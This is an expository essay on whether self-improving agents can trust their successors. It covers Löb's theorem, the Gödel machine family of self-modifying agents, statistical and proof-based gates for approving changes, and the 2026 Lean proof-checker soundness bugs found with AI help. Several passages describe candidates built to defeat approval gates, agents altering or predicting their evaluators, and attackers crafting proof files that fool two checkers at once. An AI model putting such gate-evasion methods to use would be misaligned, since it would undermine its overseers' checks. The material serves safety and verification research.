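By 2017 the researchers had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the suggester-verifier and part of a proof that it worked, but the library for model polymorphism was unfinished. They faced two main difficulties. First, the verifier has to run whatever suggester it receives, and verified software for running a program supplied as data was still a research topic. They worked around this by splicing the suggester's code into the verifier's. Second, each of the suggester's proofs had to include many definitions, among them a copy of Botworld inside the logic, and the researchers' tools took disproportionately longer as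 the number of definitions grew.

According to the slides, the remaining work would take about 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. One of those tools, Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, has since appeared. So as of 2017 nobody had a complete agent that could prove its successor safe, even in a toy world. Kumar and Fallenstein list mostly engineering difficulties. They thought the project "looks possible", but warned that proofs about real AI systems were premature because nobody knew what the specifications should be.

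### Giving up one of the conditions

Another approach is to drop one of the conditions that Löb's theorem needs. Ahrenbach does this for logics of knowledge and belief by dropping the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that they believe it, which corresponds to C3. He replaces it with a weaker requirement, that an agent believes φ only if it seems possible to them that they know φ.

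In the resulting logic, an agent can believe "if I believe p, then p is true" without believing p. Löb's theorem rules out this modest kind of self-trust for proofs. The requirement must stay weak, because if believing p implied believing that one knows p, the dropped principle would return, and so would Löb's theorem.

Ahrenbach's logic is a reasonable account of people, who are often unsure what they believe, but it is much less useful for an agent that acts on derivations. C3 is a theorem of Peano arithmetic about checking derivations, so a designer can't drop it and keep the arithmetic. Ahrenbach also doesn't show that agents using his logic could approve successors.

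### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The obstacle it poses might disappear if an agent needed only to be confident in its successor.

Christiano and colleagues consider whether the heuristic estimators they hope to build, which revise an estimate as new arguments come in, could trust themselves. Suppose such an estimator receives an argument that a second argument exists, and that the second argument would show a quantity X to be large. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate of X before seeing the second argument. They find it plausible that an estimator could do this, since Löb's theorem and similar results do not seem to apply. But this is a conjecture, and nobody has yet built such an estimator.

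Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is a worked-out method of this general kind. It gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises the probabilities as it computes. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where traders bet on which statements are true, and the method must ensure that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited loss. As a result, the system comes to trust its own later estimates. Roughly, if it learns that next year's probability for φ will be above 90%, it gives φ at least about 90% now.

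However, these guarantees hold in the long run, and the theory gives no useful estimate of when they start to hold. A method that will eventually be right to trust itself may still be wrong to do so when it hands over the dam. Kumar and Fallenstein listed support for logical induction among the improvements they wanted in the suggester-verifier design.

### Tiling results from 2025 onwards

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first theorems based on Armstrong's observation. Its agents choose whatever gives the highest expected utility, and an agent "trusts" its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the chance.

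The agents follow updateless decision theory, which selects the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a policy, a table that lists an action for every possible observation. Suppose one policy has the agent rewire itself at noon so that it will open a gate at midnight, and another has it pretend to rewire itself at noon and then open the gate at midnight. If the world responds only to outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

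This is limited progress, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. The agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so it has no later self whose reasoning it must trust, and it doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle. An agent that finds two policies equally good might also pick the one with the rewiring.

The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate its own choices. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, red has an expected value of $4.50 and green has an expected value of $1. It presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself.

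Demski and colleagues can prove that this version does not want to modify itself if they assume there are no such traps. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. They replace it with narrower assumptions, including "faith in joint argmax", which is roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its later self as by fixing that choice now. The designer still has to add this form of self-trust, just as the logicians had to add an axiom, but here it does not lead to inconsistency.

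A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if that faith is slightly misplaced. If the agent misjudges the utility of its later choice by some amount, a self-modification can look better than no modification by at most that amount. This apparent advantage disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, in every situation the modification could affect. It is unknown whether a real learning system would meet that condition.

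### Does the obstacle matter if agents don't reason by proof?

No AI system in wide use decides what to do by searching for proofs in a single theory, so it is fair to ask whether any of this matters. A proof about a river is also only as good as its assumptions about the river, so insisting on proof may create the obstacle without adding much safety.

Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to use some kind of formal logic when it needs to be very sure of a property of its successor's source code, which is a mathematical object. They agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about physical things such as rivers and dams. The more changes the system makes, the more certain it needs to be about each one. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent's goals, a billion changes will include about a thousand that do.

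The five lines about the button also answer Armstrong, because they do not involve axioms or derivations and require only an agent with enough trust in its later reasoning. A 2013 system by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein found that almost the same postponement argument defeats it. Using probabilities therefore avoids Löb's theorem but does not necessarily prevent the postponement problem.

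Another objection is about which systems face the problem. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 post in which Demski looked for people to work on tiling, a reader agrees that the obstacle matters for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. But the reader would rather see research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes, while what the system learns can become very powerful. The wallet and the Airlock are fixed in this way, and so is the old program that still controls the gates.

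I think that objection is the strongest one, for now. An agent needs to approve its own successor only if nobody else can. As long as people or an unchanging checker approve each change, the agent can improve a great deal without proving that its own theory is sound. The obstacle returns if the checker has to change and the agent alone has to approve that change. Even then, the theorem in its strict form applies only to agents that require proof. But the button example also applies to other agents, and it is a reason to distrust any design that lets an agent act solely on the grounds that its later self will have had a good reason.

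### Agents that cooperate because each can prove the other will

Löb's theorem can also help agents that act on proofs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each.

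Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A mean that the first copy cooperates, and B that the second does:

1. A ↔ □B, from the first copy's code.
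2. B ↔ □A, from the second copy's code.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a derivation of both statements yields a derivation of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both copies cooperate. Line 4 is a reflection principle, which the dam program could not have. The theory can prove it here without any general trust in its own proofs, because the programs' code makes them cooperate if a proof of cooperation exists. The dam case has no such link, since proving that the water will stay down does not hold it back.

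FairBot also looks safe from exploitation, since it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will. That guarantee assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove that a program that always defects will cooperate, and FairBot would cooperate and get nothing. FairBot also can't establish the guarantee for itself. "If I cooperate, so does my opponent" is equivalent to □B → B, where B means that the opponent cooperates and □B means that Peano arithmetic proves B. Peano arithmetic proves □B → B only when it already proves B.

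The same limit affects PrudentBot, a program that cooperates with FairBot but exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. To tell the two apart, it tries to prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against that program only because Peano arithmetic has no proof that the program will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that it lacks such a proof. PrudentBot therefore runs this check in a stronger theory, which adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom.

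These programs depend on whether a proof exists at all, and no real program can always determine that. Andrew Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. As Ahrenbach describes it, the result allows programs with bounded resources to cooperate with copies of themselves and with other programs whose cooperation they can prove. Such a program searches for a proof up to a fixed length and acts on the one it finds. This is explicit-proof acceptance, so the program can cooperate without proving that its theory is sound. People who rely on the program not to be exploited still have to believe the theory is sound.

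## Judging how self-improving agents approve changes

An agent that rewrites itself needs a gate, a procedure for deciding which proposed changes to adopt. The strictest gate requires a proof that a change is worth making. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine around that requirement, but most later self-improving systems use tests instead.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The initial software has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher looks for useful rewrites.

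The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. Another axiom defines the machine's utility, for example its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

The searcher runs many small programs that build derivations line by line. They can add an axiom, apply a rule, or record what a part of the machine's memory currently contains. They can also propose a replacement for the machine's software. The machine runs the replacement only when a derivation ends in a "target theorem" of this form:

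utility of switching at time t > utility of not switching at time t

Suppose the machine will run for 1,000,000 steps, and pressing a lever earns 1 point a step, the most that any step can earn. The machine is in the middle of a long set-up calculation that earns nothing. After step 1,000, it could switch to a program that only presses the lever, which would earn 999,000 points. If it doesn't switch, it earns nothing in step 1,001, so it can earn at most 998,999 points. This gives a short derivation of the target theorem, and the machine switches. The new program has no proof searcher, so the machine can't rewrite itself again.

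Schmidhuber argues that every rewrite a Gödel machine proves useful is globally optimal. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find a better replacement, so the utility of not switching already takes later discoveries into account. If waiting were worth more, the theorem that switching now is better would be false. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms and initial proof search. The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, or can't prove useful in time.

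### Does the Gödel machine trust its future proofs?

The machine adopts a rewrite after constructing one particular derivation. This is explicit-proof acceptance, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it.

The optimality argument depends on the target theorem being true. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak in general, because consistent axioms can describe the world wrongly. If an axiom assigned the lever 1 point per step when it actually earned nothing, the derivation would still be valid, and the machine would press the lever for the rest of its lifetime. The argument needs sound axioms, and the designer has to vouch for them.

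Löb's theorem can still make some target theorems hard to prove. In the lever example, the new program proves nothing, and the old one can earn at most 1 point a step whatever it does. A different replacement might keep the proof searcher but make part of it twice as fast. Schmidhuber suggests that such a change may be easy to prove worthwhile, but finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good. If the machine must prove this from the general claim that whatever it proves about utility is true, it faces the Löbian obstacle.

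Schmidhuber points out that a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later changes that the rewrite affects. This makes the theorem harder to prove. A limited lifetime helps in principle, because the machine could work out everything its searcher would do in the time left. But simulating the full search could take as long as the search itself.

Finding any useful derivation may also take far too long. The initial searcher gives shorter programs more of its time. With 10 possible instructions, a particular 12-instruction program gets about a trillionth of the time. The search is still optimal in Schmidhuber's technical sense, because this factor of a trillion does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

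*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that there was no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents appeared. Those agents borrow the idea of self-rewriting but generally drop the proof requirement. There is no clear evidence that anyone has built a practical Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's sense.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) hold that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system therefore tries out each change.

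It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and some Python code. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
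3. The resulting agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a larger set.
4. The agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase.

The fourth step doesn't require a higher score. Scores affect an agent's chance of becoming a parent, but even a low-scoring agent keeps some chance. This was useful because two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents.

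After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It rose more on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so some of the larger gain probably comes from choosing agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

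Much of the improvement is nevertheless real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent's code solved 19.0% with the same model. Its new features included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

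The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues also ran them in sandboxes with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, selection could make the problem worse with each generation.

This system accepts changes based on test scores rather than proofs, and those scores vary by chance. An agent that solves 40% of tasks on average could easily score 6 percentage points too high or too low on a random sample of 60 tasks, so a test of that size can't reliably detect a 2-point improvement.

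### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Testing more changes makes it more likely that a useless one will pass. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change. If 40 useless changes go through independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. For a total limit of 5%, the kth test can have an error limit of 0.05/(k(k + 1)):

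| Test | Error limit for this test | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.833% | 3.333% |
| 3 | 0.417% | 3.75% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.545% |

The total after n tests is 5% × n/(n + 1), which never reaches 5%. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the overall limit holds however many tests there are, even if earlier results influence which changes the system proposes later.

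The system has to fix the candidate and the error limit before it draws new test data. Failed tests also use up their share of the budget. The candidate must not be able to alter the evaluator, the data or the budget record. A new evaluator would need its own justification, because tests under the old rules don't show whether the new rules are valid.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on an image classifier. The first proposed change was to continue training with a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments at each step. In 25,000 draws from a pool of test images, the new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. The difference was far beyond chance, so the system adopted the new version. The system then trained a second candidate from that version, and the candidate scored 0.43 points higher on the development images. In the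 formal test, the candidate was right and the adopted version wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system rejected the candidate.

A demonstration with two decisions can't measure the long-run error rate, so Wu and colleagues also ran simulations. In one, the system adjusted a numerical integration program's settings. Accepting changes after only a quick test led to at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical gate accepted no bad changes and finished with slightly better settings, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% limit on each test also let through no bad changes, and it needed fewer evaluations than the gate.

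The falling limits also make small improvements harder to detect. In another simulation, an ordinary 5% test recognised a small improvement about 29% of the time, while the same test with the limit for test 10 recognised it less than 5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the information from each test stays within a fixed bound, a gate of this kind will accept only finitely many changes, though they can't say when the last one will come.

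The guarantee is also narrower than Schmidhuber's. With at least 95% probability, every accepted change improves the chosen score, but making the change may not be better than continuing to search. The gate doesn't require a derivation to accept a change. The proof that it rarely makes mistakes is ordinary mathematics about the gate.

### Other gates in use by 2026

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is likely to be. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore rank highly if its descendants do well.

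*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The machine works in separate periods to keep the standard of judgement reasonably stable. But scores may not be comparable across periods, so rising scores are weaker evidence of progress than they would be with a fixed evaluator.

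SEA, from July 2026, combines statistical tests with a fixed error budget, and one of its controllers builds directly on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Safe Harness, from September, also certifies changes from limited data. It analyzes the difficulty of generating good changes separately from the difficulty of certifying them. Hyperagents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

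None of these gates requires a formal proof that a change is beneficial, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them, but they have a different limit.

### A candidate that does the opposite of what the gate expects

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate that always reaches a decision could be both reliable, meaning it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that is.

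They begin with a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current agent, p, outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate, q, does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't reliable. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Every gate that always reaches a decision therefore fails on some candidate. Kleene's recursion theorem lets q refer to its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself.

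The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another. It also works if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. The list can be a candidate like q followed by endless copies of p. The candidate performs badly if the gate picks it, but is an improvement on p if the gate picks a copy of p or nothing.

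Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses 10 coins and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. Another program could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and take the majority answer. That program would be a gate that never makes a mistake, which the theorem rules out.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. An agent that sees enough decisions may also learn to predict the gate. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult people, because a person isn't a program that always halts with an answer, so it leaves open whether people can do better.

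Moser and colleagues have formalised their three main theorems in Lean. They acknowledge that the first is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs do, but they add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. These results concern the worst case, so a gate could still work well on the changes a real agent proposes.

### Restrictions that restore a guarantee

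The candidate q fails under a time limit. Suppose the score counts only answers that arrive within 1,000 steps, and the gate examines at most 50 proposals. The gate can run each proposal for 1,000 steps and choose one that scores higher than the current agent. But q would need more than 1,000 steps to run this gate, so it would score 0.

The gate is now both reliable and complete, but only for the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how that score can rise while the agent gets worse. Take 10 tasks, and an agent that solves all of them too slowly for the limit. Each update makes one solution fast and ruins another:

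| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Score with time limit | Score without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts five updates that all meet its standard, but afterward the agent can solve only half as many tasks as it could at the start. Nobody has tried to manipulate the gate. Occasionally testing the agent with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

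Knowing the task in advance can restore a stronger guarantee. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) describes an agent that learns a rule by questioning a teacher who is always right. In one example, the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers 1 if the sum is odd. The agent could ask about 3, 5 and 6, but the answer for 6 follows from the other two, so two possible rules would remain. A fixed gate rejects the question about 6, and the agent asks about 1 instead. The answers for 3, 5 and 1 identify the rule, so the agent is right about every whole number.

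The agent may rewrite the program that chooses its questions any number of times, because the gate checks that each question adds information. The guarantee depends on knowing in advance what form the rule takes and which questions are enough to determine it. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out from arbitrary programs which questions are enough.

### Proved improvements that make learning impossible

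An approval rule that requires valid proofs can still let through changes that damage an agent if the proofs are about the wrong quantity. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that change themselves only after proving that a change immediately raises their utility, which they calculate from limited data.

Suppose the agent predicts yes or no from a number between −1 and 1, using the sign of a polynomial. Its utility is the share of its examples that it gets right. A polynomial of high enough degree can match any set of answers. Degree 99 is enough for 100 different points, even if coin tosses decided the answers. The agent may be able to prove, correctly, that a higher degree raises its utility, but a perfect score would be no evidence that it can predict new cases.

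Capacity measures how varied a set of predictors is. One measure is the largest number of points for which the set can match every possible combination of answers. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent is guaranteed to remain able to learn from any data source if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every set of predictors its changes could lead to. They assume that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source.

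The recommended approach requires a change to pass two gates. It must improve results on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep the agent within a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. For an agent that fits polynomials, the second gate would cap the polynomial's degree. Switching to a faster way of fitting a polynomial of the same degree wouldn't increase capacity, so that change would only need to pass the first gate.

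### Gates that may reject good changes

A gate is easy to make reliable if it doesn't have to accept every improvement, since a gate that rejects everything never approves a bad change. Moser and colleagues point to proof-checking as a more useful option. If a gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement, and the proof system is sound, then every accepted change is an improvement. However, the gate will also reject infinitely many improvements.

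For example, suppose the current agent searches for a contradiction in the gate's theory T and outputs 1 if it finds one. If T is consistent, the search never ends and the agent scores 0. A new agent that always outputs 1 is then an improvement. But proving this in T would also prove that T is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the gate can never receive a valid proof. A gate with a stronger theory could accept this change but would miss other improvements.

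Moser and colleagues' result limits which changes a program can correctly sort into improvements and non-improvements. It applies to benchmarks, statistical tests, language models and proof checkers, even when the gate is sound. Löb's theorem is a separate obstacle that arises when an agent must prove in advance that every change its gate will accept is good, even if the gate is allowed to reject many good changes.

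A fixed proof-checking gate can work within both limits, because it checks one derivation at a time and can decline a change that has no derivation. Schmidhuber's machine can change its gate, since a rewrite may replace the proof searcher and the rule for accepting changes. When it does, the first target theorem has to cover any changes the new gate would accept.

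## When a proof checker accepts a false proof

A gate that accepts only proved changes depends on its proof checker never accepting a false proof. The Airlock depends on this too, as does anyone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it. In 2026, some widely used checkers repeatedly accepted false proofs, and AI models helped find many of the faults.

When a proof checker accepts a false proof, programmers say it has a soundness bug. The standard way to expose one is to get the checker to accept a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = S0, since any theorem then follows.

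### The bugs of 2026

In March, a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, though it found some in independent checkers for Lean. The person who ran it cautioned that the work on Rocq had better expert guidance, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the two systems. Finding no contradictions was also weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no bugs, as became clear that summer.

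On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a program in that position already had more direct ways to do this. The bug didn't affect comparator, which exports a proof as plain data before checking it.

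The next bug was more serious, and it came to light through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 3, for example, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of the verified checker Candle, published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked "sorry", and both Lean and a week-old version of the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

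According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. The kernel had been skipping a type check on one part of a complicated kind of definition. Lean's front end, which translates what people write, does make this check, so a bad definition could reach the kernel only by bypassing the front end.

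Nanoda also performed the check that Lean's official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's file exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date nanoda rejected the disproof. According to Lean's notes of 28 July, Comparator gave no protection if it ran only the official kernel. Lean4Lean didn't help either, because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official kernel.

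More repairs followed, and Lean's notes of 10 August list twelve changes to the kernel, including the two from July. Five of the twelve fixed soundness bugs, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five bugs, including the Collatz one, could have led a comparator user who ran no second kernel to accept a false proof.

On 21 August came repairs for three more faults, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models:

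- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change its answer to a later one. An OpenAI agent built two different false proofs on this, and nanoda rejects both.
- When the kernel had to decide whether something was a proposition, it sometimes answered "no" where it should have rejected the input as malformed. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean doesn't have this bug.
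- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. This affected the official kernel but not kernels built without that runtime.

According to Lean's notes of 14 September, all three needed deliberately constructed input. They were a risk mainly to people checking files from an untrusted prover, since a mathematician checking her own work would have been very unlikely to encounter them.

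The release of 14 September also repaired a fault outside the kernel. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes finding it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. In one extreme case, its logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both versions could derive a contradiction and, from it, Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

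A Lean developer proposed a fix for the underlying memory problem about 90 minutes after the firm reported it, and the fix was in place after about three hours. Removing the remaining mismatch took five days. The kernel had worked correctly throughout. The fake proof used the `native_decide` command, which makes Lean accept the result of compiled code as an axiom. That extra axiom appeared in the output of `#print axioms`, where anyone following the acceptance procedure for AI-written proofs would have seen it.

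### Why these were programming errors

The contradictions of 2026 did not result from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A checker for a theory T can accept a false theorem in two ways. T may be unsound, so that the checker correctly accepts a derivation of something false, or the checker may accept a file that isn't a derivation in T. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) draws this distinction and attributes the Lean cases to faulty checking. De Moura likewise calls the Collatz bug "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

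The Collatz repair supports him. Lean's rules already excluded the bad definition, which is why the front end rejected it. The developers added the missing check to the kernel without changing the theory. If the theory had been inconsistent, every correct checker would have accepted a proof of a contradiction, and the developers would have had to change an axiom or a rule.

Gödel's theorem doesn't predict bugs of this sort. The wallet with a budget of 100 could use a small proof system that handles only sums, which is far too weak for the theorem to apply. A programmer could still write a checker for it that fails to carry a digit and accepts 60 + 50 ≤ 100. Conversely, removing every bug from Lean's kernel wouldn't let Lean prove its own consistency. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* notes that people who rely on a Lean proof of a program's safety also rely at least on that consistency. They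 still do now that the bugs have been fixed.

It is clear whether the program or the theory is at fault only if someone has written the theory down separately. Thomas, a Lean programmer who contributed to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* (2026), complains that parts of Lean's theory amount to "whatever the kernel accepts". Where that is true, no one can show that a checker breaks a rule, because the rule exists only as code. Carneiro wrote formal typing rules for the verification of Lean4Lean, in an attempt to supply the missing description.

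### How much a second checker helps

A second checker helps only when it rejects a false proof that the first accepts, so its value depends on how often the same mistake occurs in both.

Suppose a checker accepts a particular false proof with probability 1%. If a second checker is equally reliable and fails independently, the probability that both accept it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that some mistakes are common to all the checkers, perhaps because their authors misunderstood the same rule. Let a shared mistake let the false proof through with probability 0.2%, and let each checker also have a 0.8% chance of accepting it through a mistake of its own. Each checker alone still fails about 1% of the time. Both fail if there is a shared mistake, or if there isn't one and each makes its own:

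0.002 + 0.998 × 0.008² ≈ 0.00206, or about 0.21%

| Relation between the checkers | One accepts | Two accept | Three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| A fifth of the risk shared | 1% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Copies of the same code | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the checkers share a fifth of the risk, adding a second one makes the result about five times safer, rather than the hundred times safer it would be if the checkers shared no risk. A third adds almost nothing. Replacing one of the checkers with one that shares less with the others would help more.

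The 2026 bugs include examples of each row in the table. Lean and nanoda had unrelated bugs in the Collatz case, but both mishandled the question about propositions. Lean4Lean copied Lean's handling of definitions like those in the Collatz case. Two kernels by different people can also depend on the same library. According to its notes of 21 August, Lean raised its minimum version of GMP, a library for calculating with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce false results. Another kernel would catch these errors only if it didn't use the same faulty library.

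These figures apply only if the false proof arrives at random, but an attacker can design a single file to exploit separate bugs in two checkers. This requires both bugs to be unrepaired at the same time. Suppose each checker has one usable bug a year, and an attacker has 10 days to exploit it before the repair reaches the user. If the two periods fall at random, they overlap for an average of 10 × 10/365 days a year, or about 6½ hours. If the user installs every repair 30 days late, both periods last 40 days and the average overlap grows to 40 × 40/365, or about 4.4 days a year, which is 16 times as long.

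The timing of the periods may not be random, though. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug became known just before Lean's, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, the Lean developer who reviewed the Collatz repair, suggested that models strong enough to find this bug had only just become available. If so, people will tend to find bugs in several checkers at about the same time, even when the bugs are unrelated.

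### Many kernels or a smaller one

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works if the user keeps both kernels current, because the disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and one of those bugs had already been fixed. Lean's slides from June, before the Collatz case, gave another reason for having several kernels, which is that a disagreement between two of them reveals a bug that neither would catch alone.

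The later record mostly supports him. According to Lean's notes, a current version of nanoda was not affected by three of four faults found in the official kernel or its runtime. The four were the Collatz bug and the three that Selsam reported. The exception shows a real weakness of this approach, since two programmers who implement the same complicated rule can easily make the same mistake.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, asks instead why the rules have to be so complicated. He wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic, in response to the Collatz disproof. He says he isn't gloating, because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and for all he knows "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". He argues that how much damage a mistake can do depends on where it is.

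A Lean user can define the whole numbers by declaring that each one is either 0 or the next number after a whole number. The kernel works out the matching rule of induction and adds it to the theory. If the kernel's code for this step has a bug, the new rule may be false and may lead to a contradiction. In Isabelle/HOL, a program outside the kernel builds a suitable collection of objects from simpler ones and proves the rule of induction in small steps. If that program has a bug, the kernel rejects the proof and the user gets an error message.

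The Collatz bug was in this part of Lean, which supports Paulson's argument. But a smaller kernel also has drawbacks. Lean and Rocq store complete proofs, so another checker can examine them, and their kernels can run recursive functions directly. If every such calculation had to be broken into elementary steps, stored proofs could become enormous, as Davis found with Milawa's core checker. The HOL family largely avoids this problem by not storing proofs, but that leaves less for an independent checker to examine.

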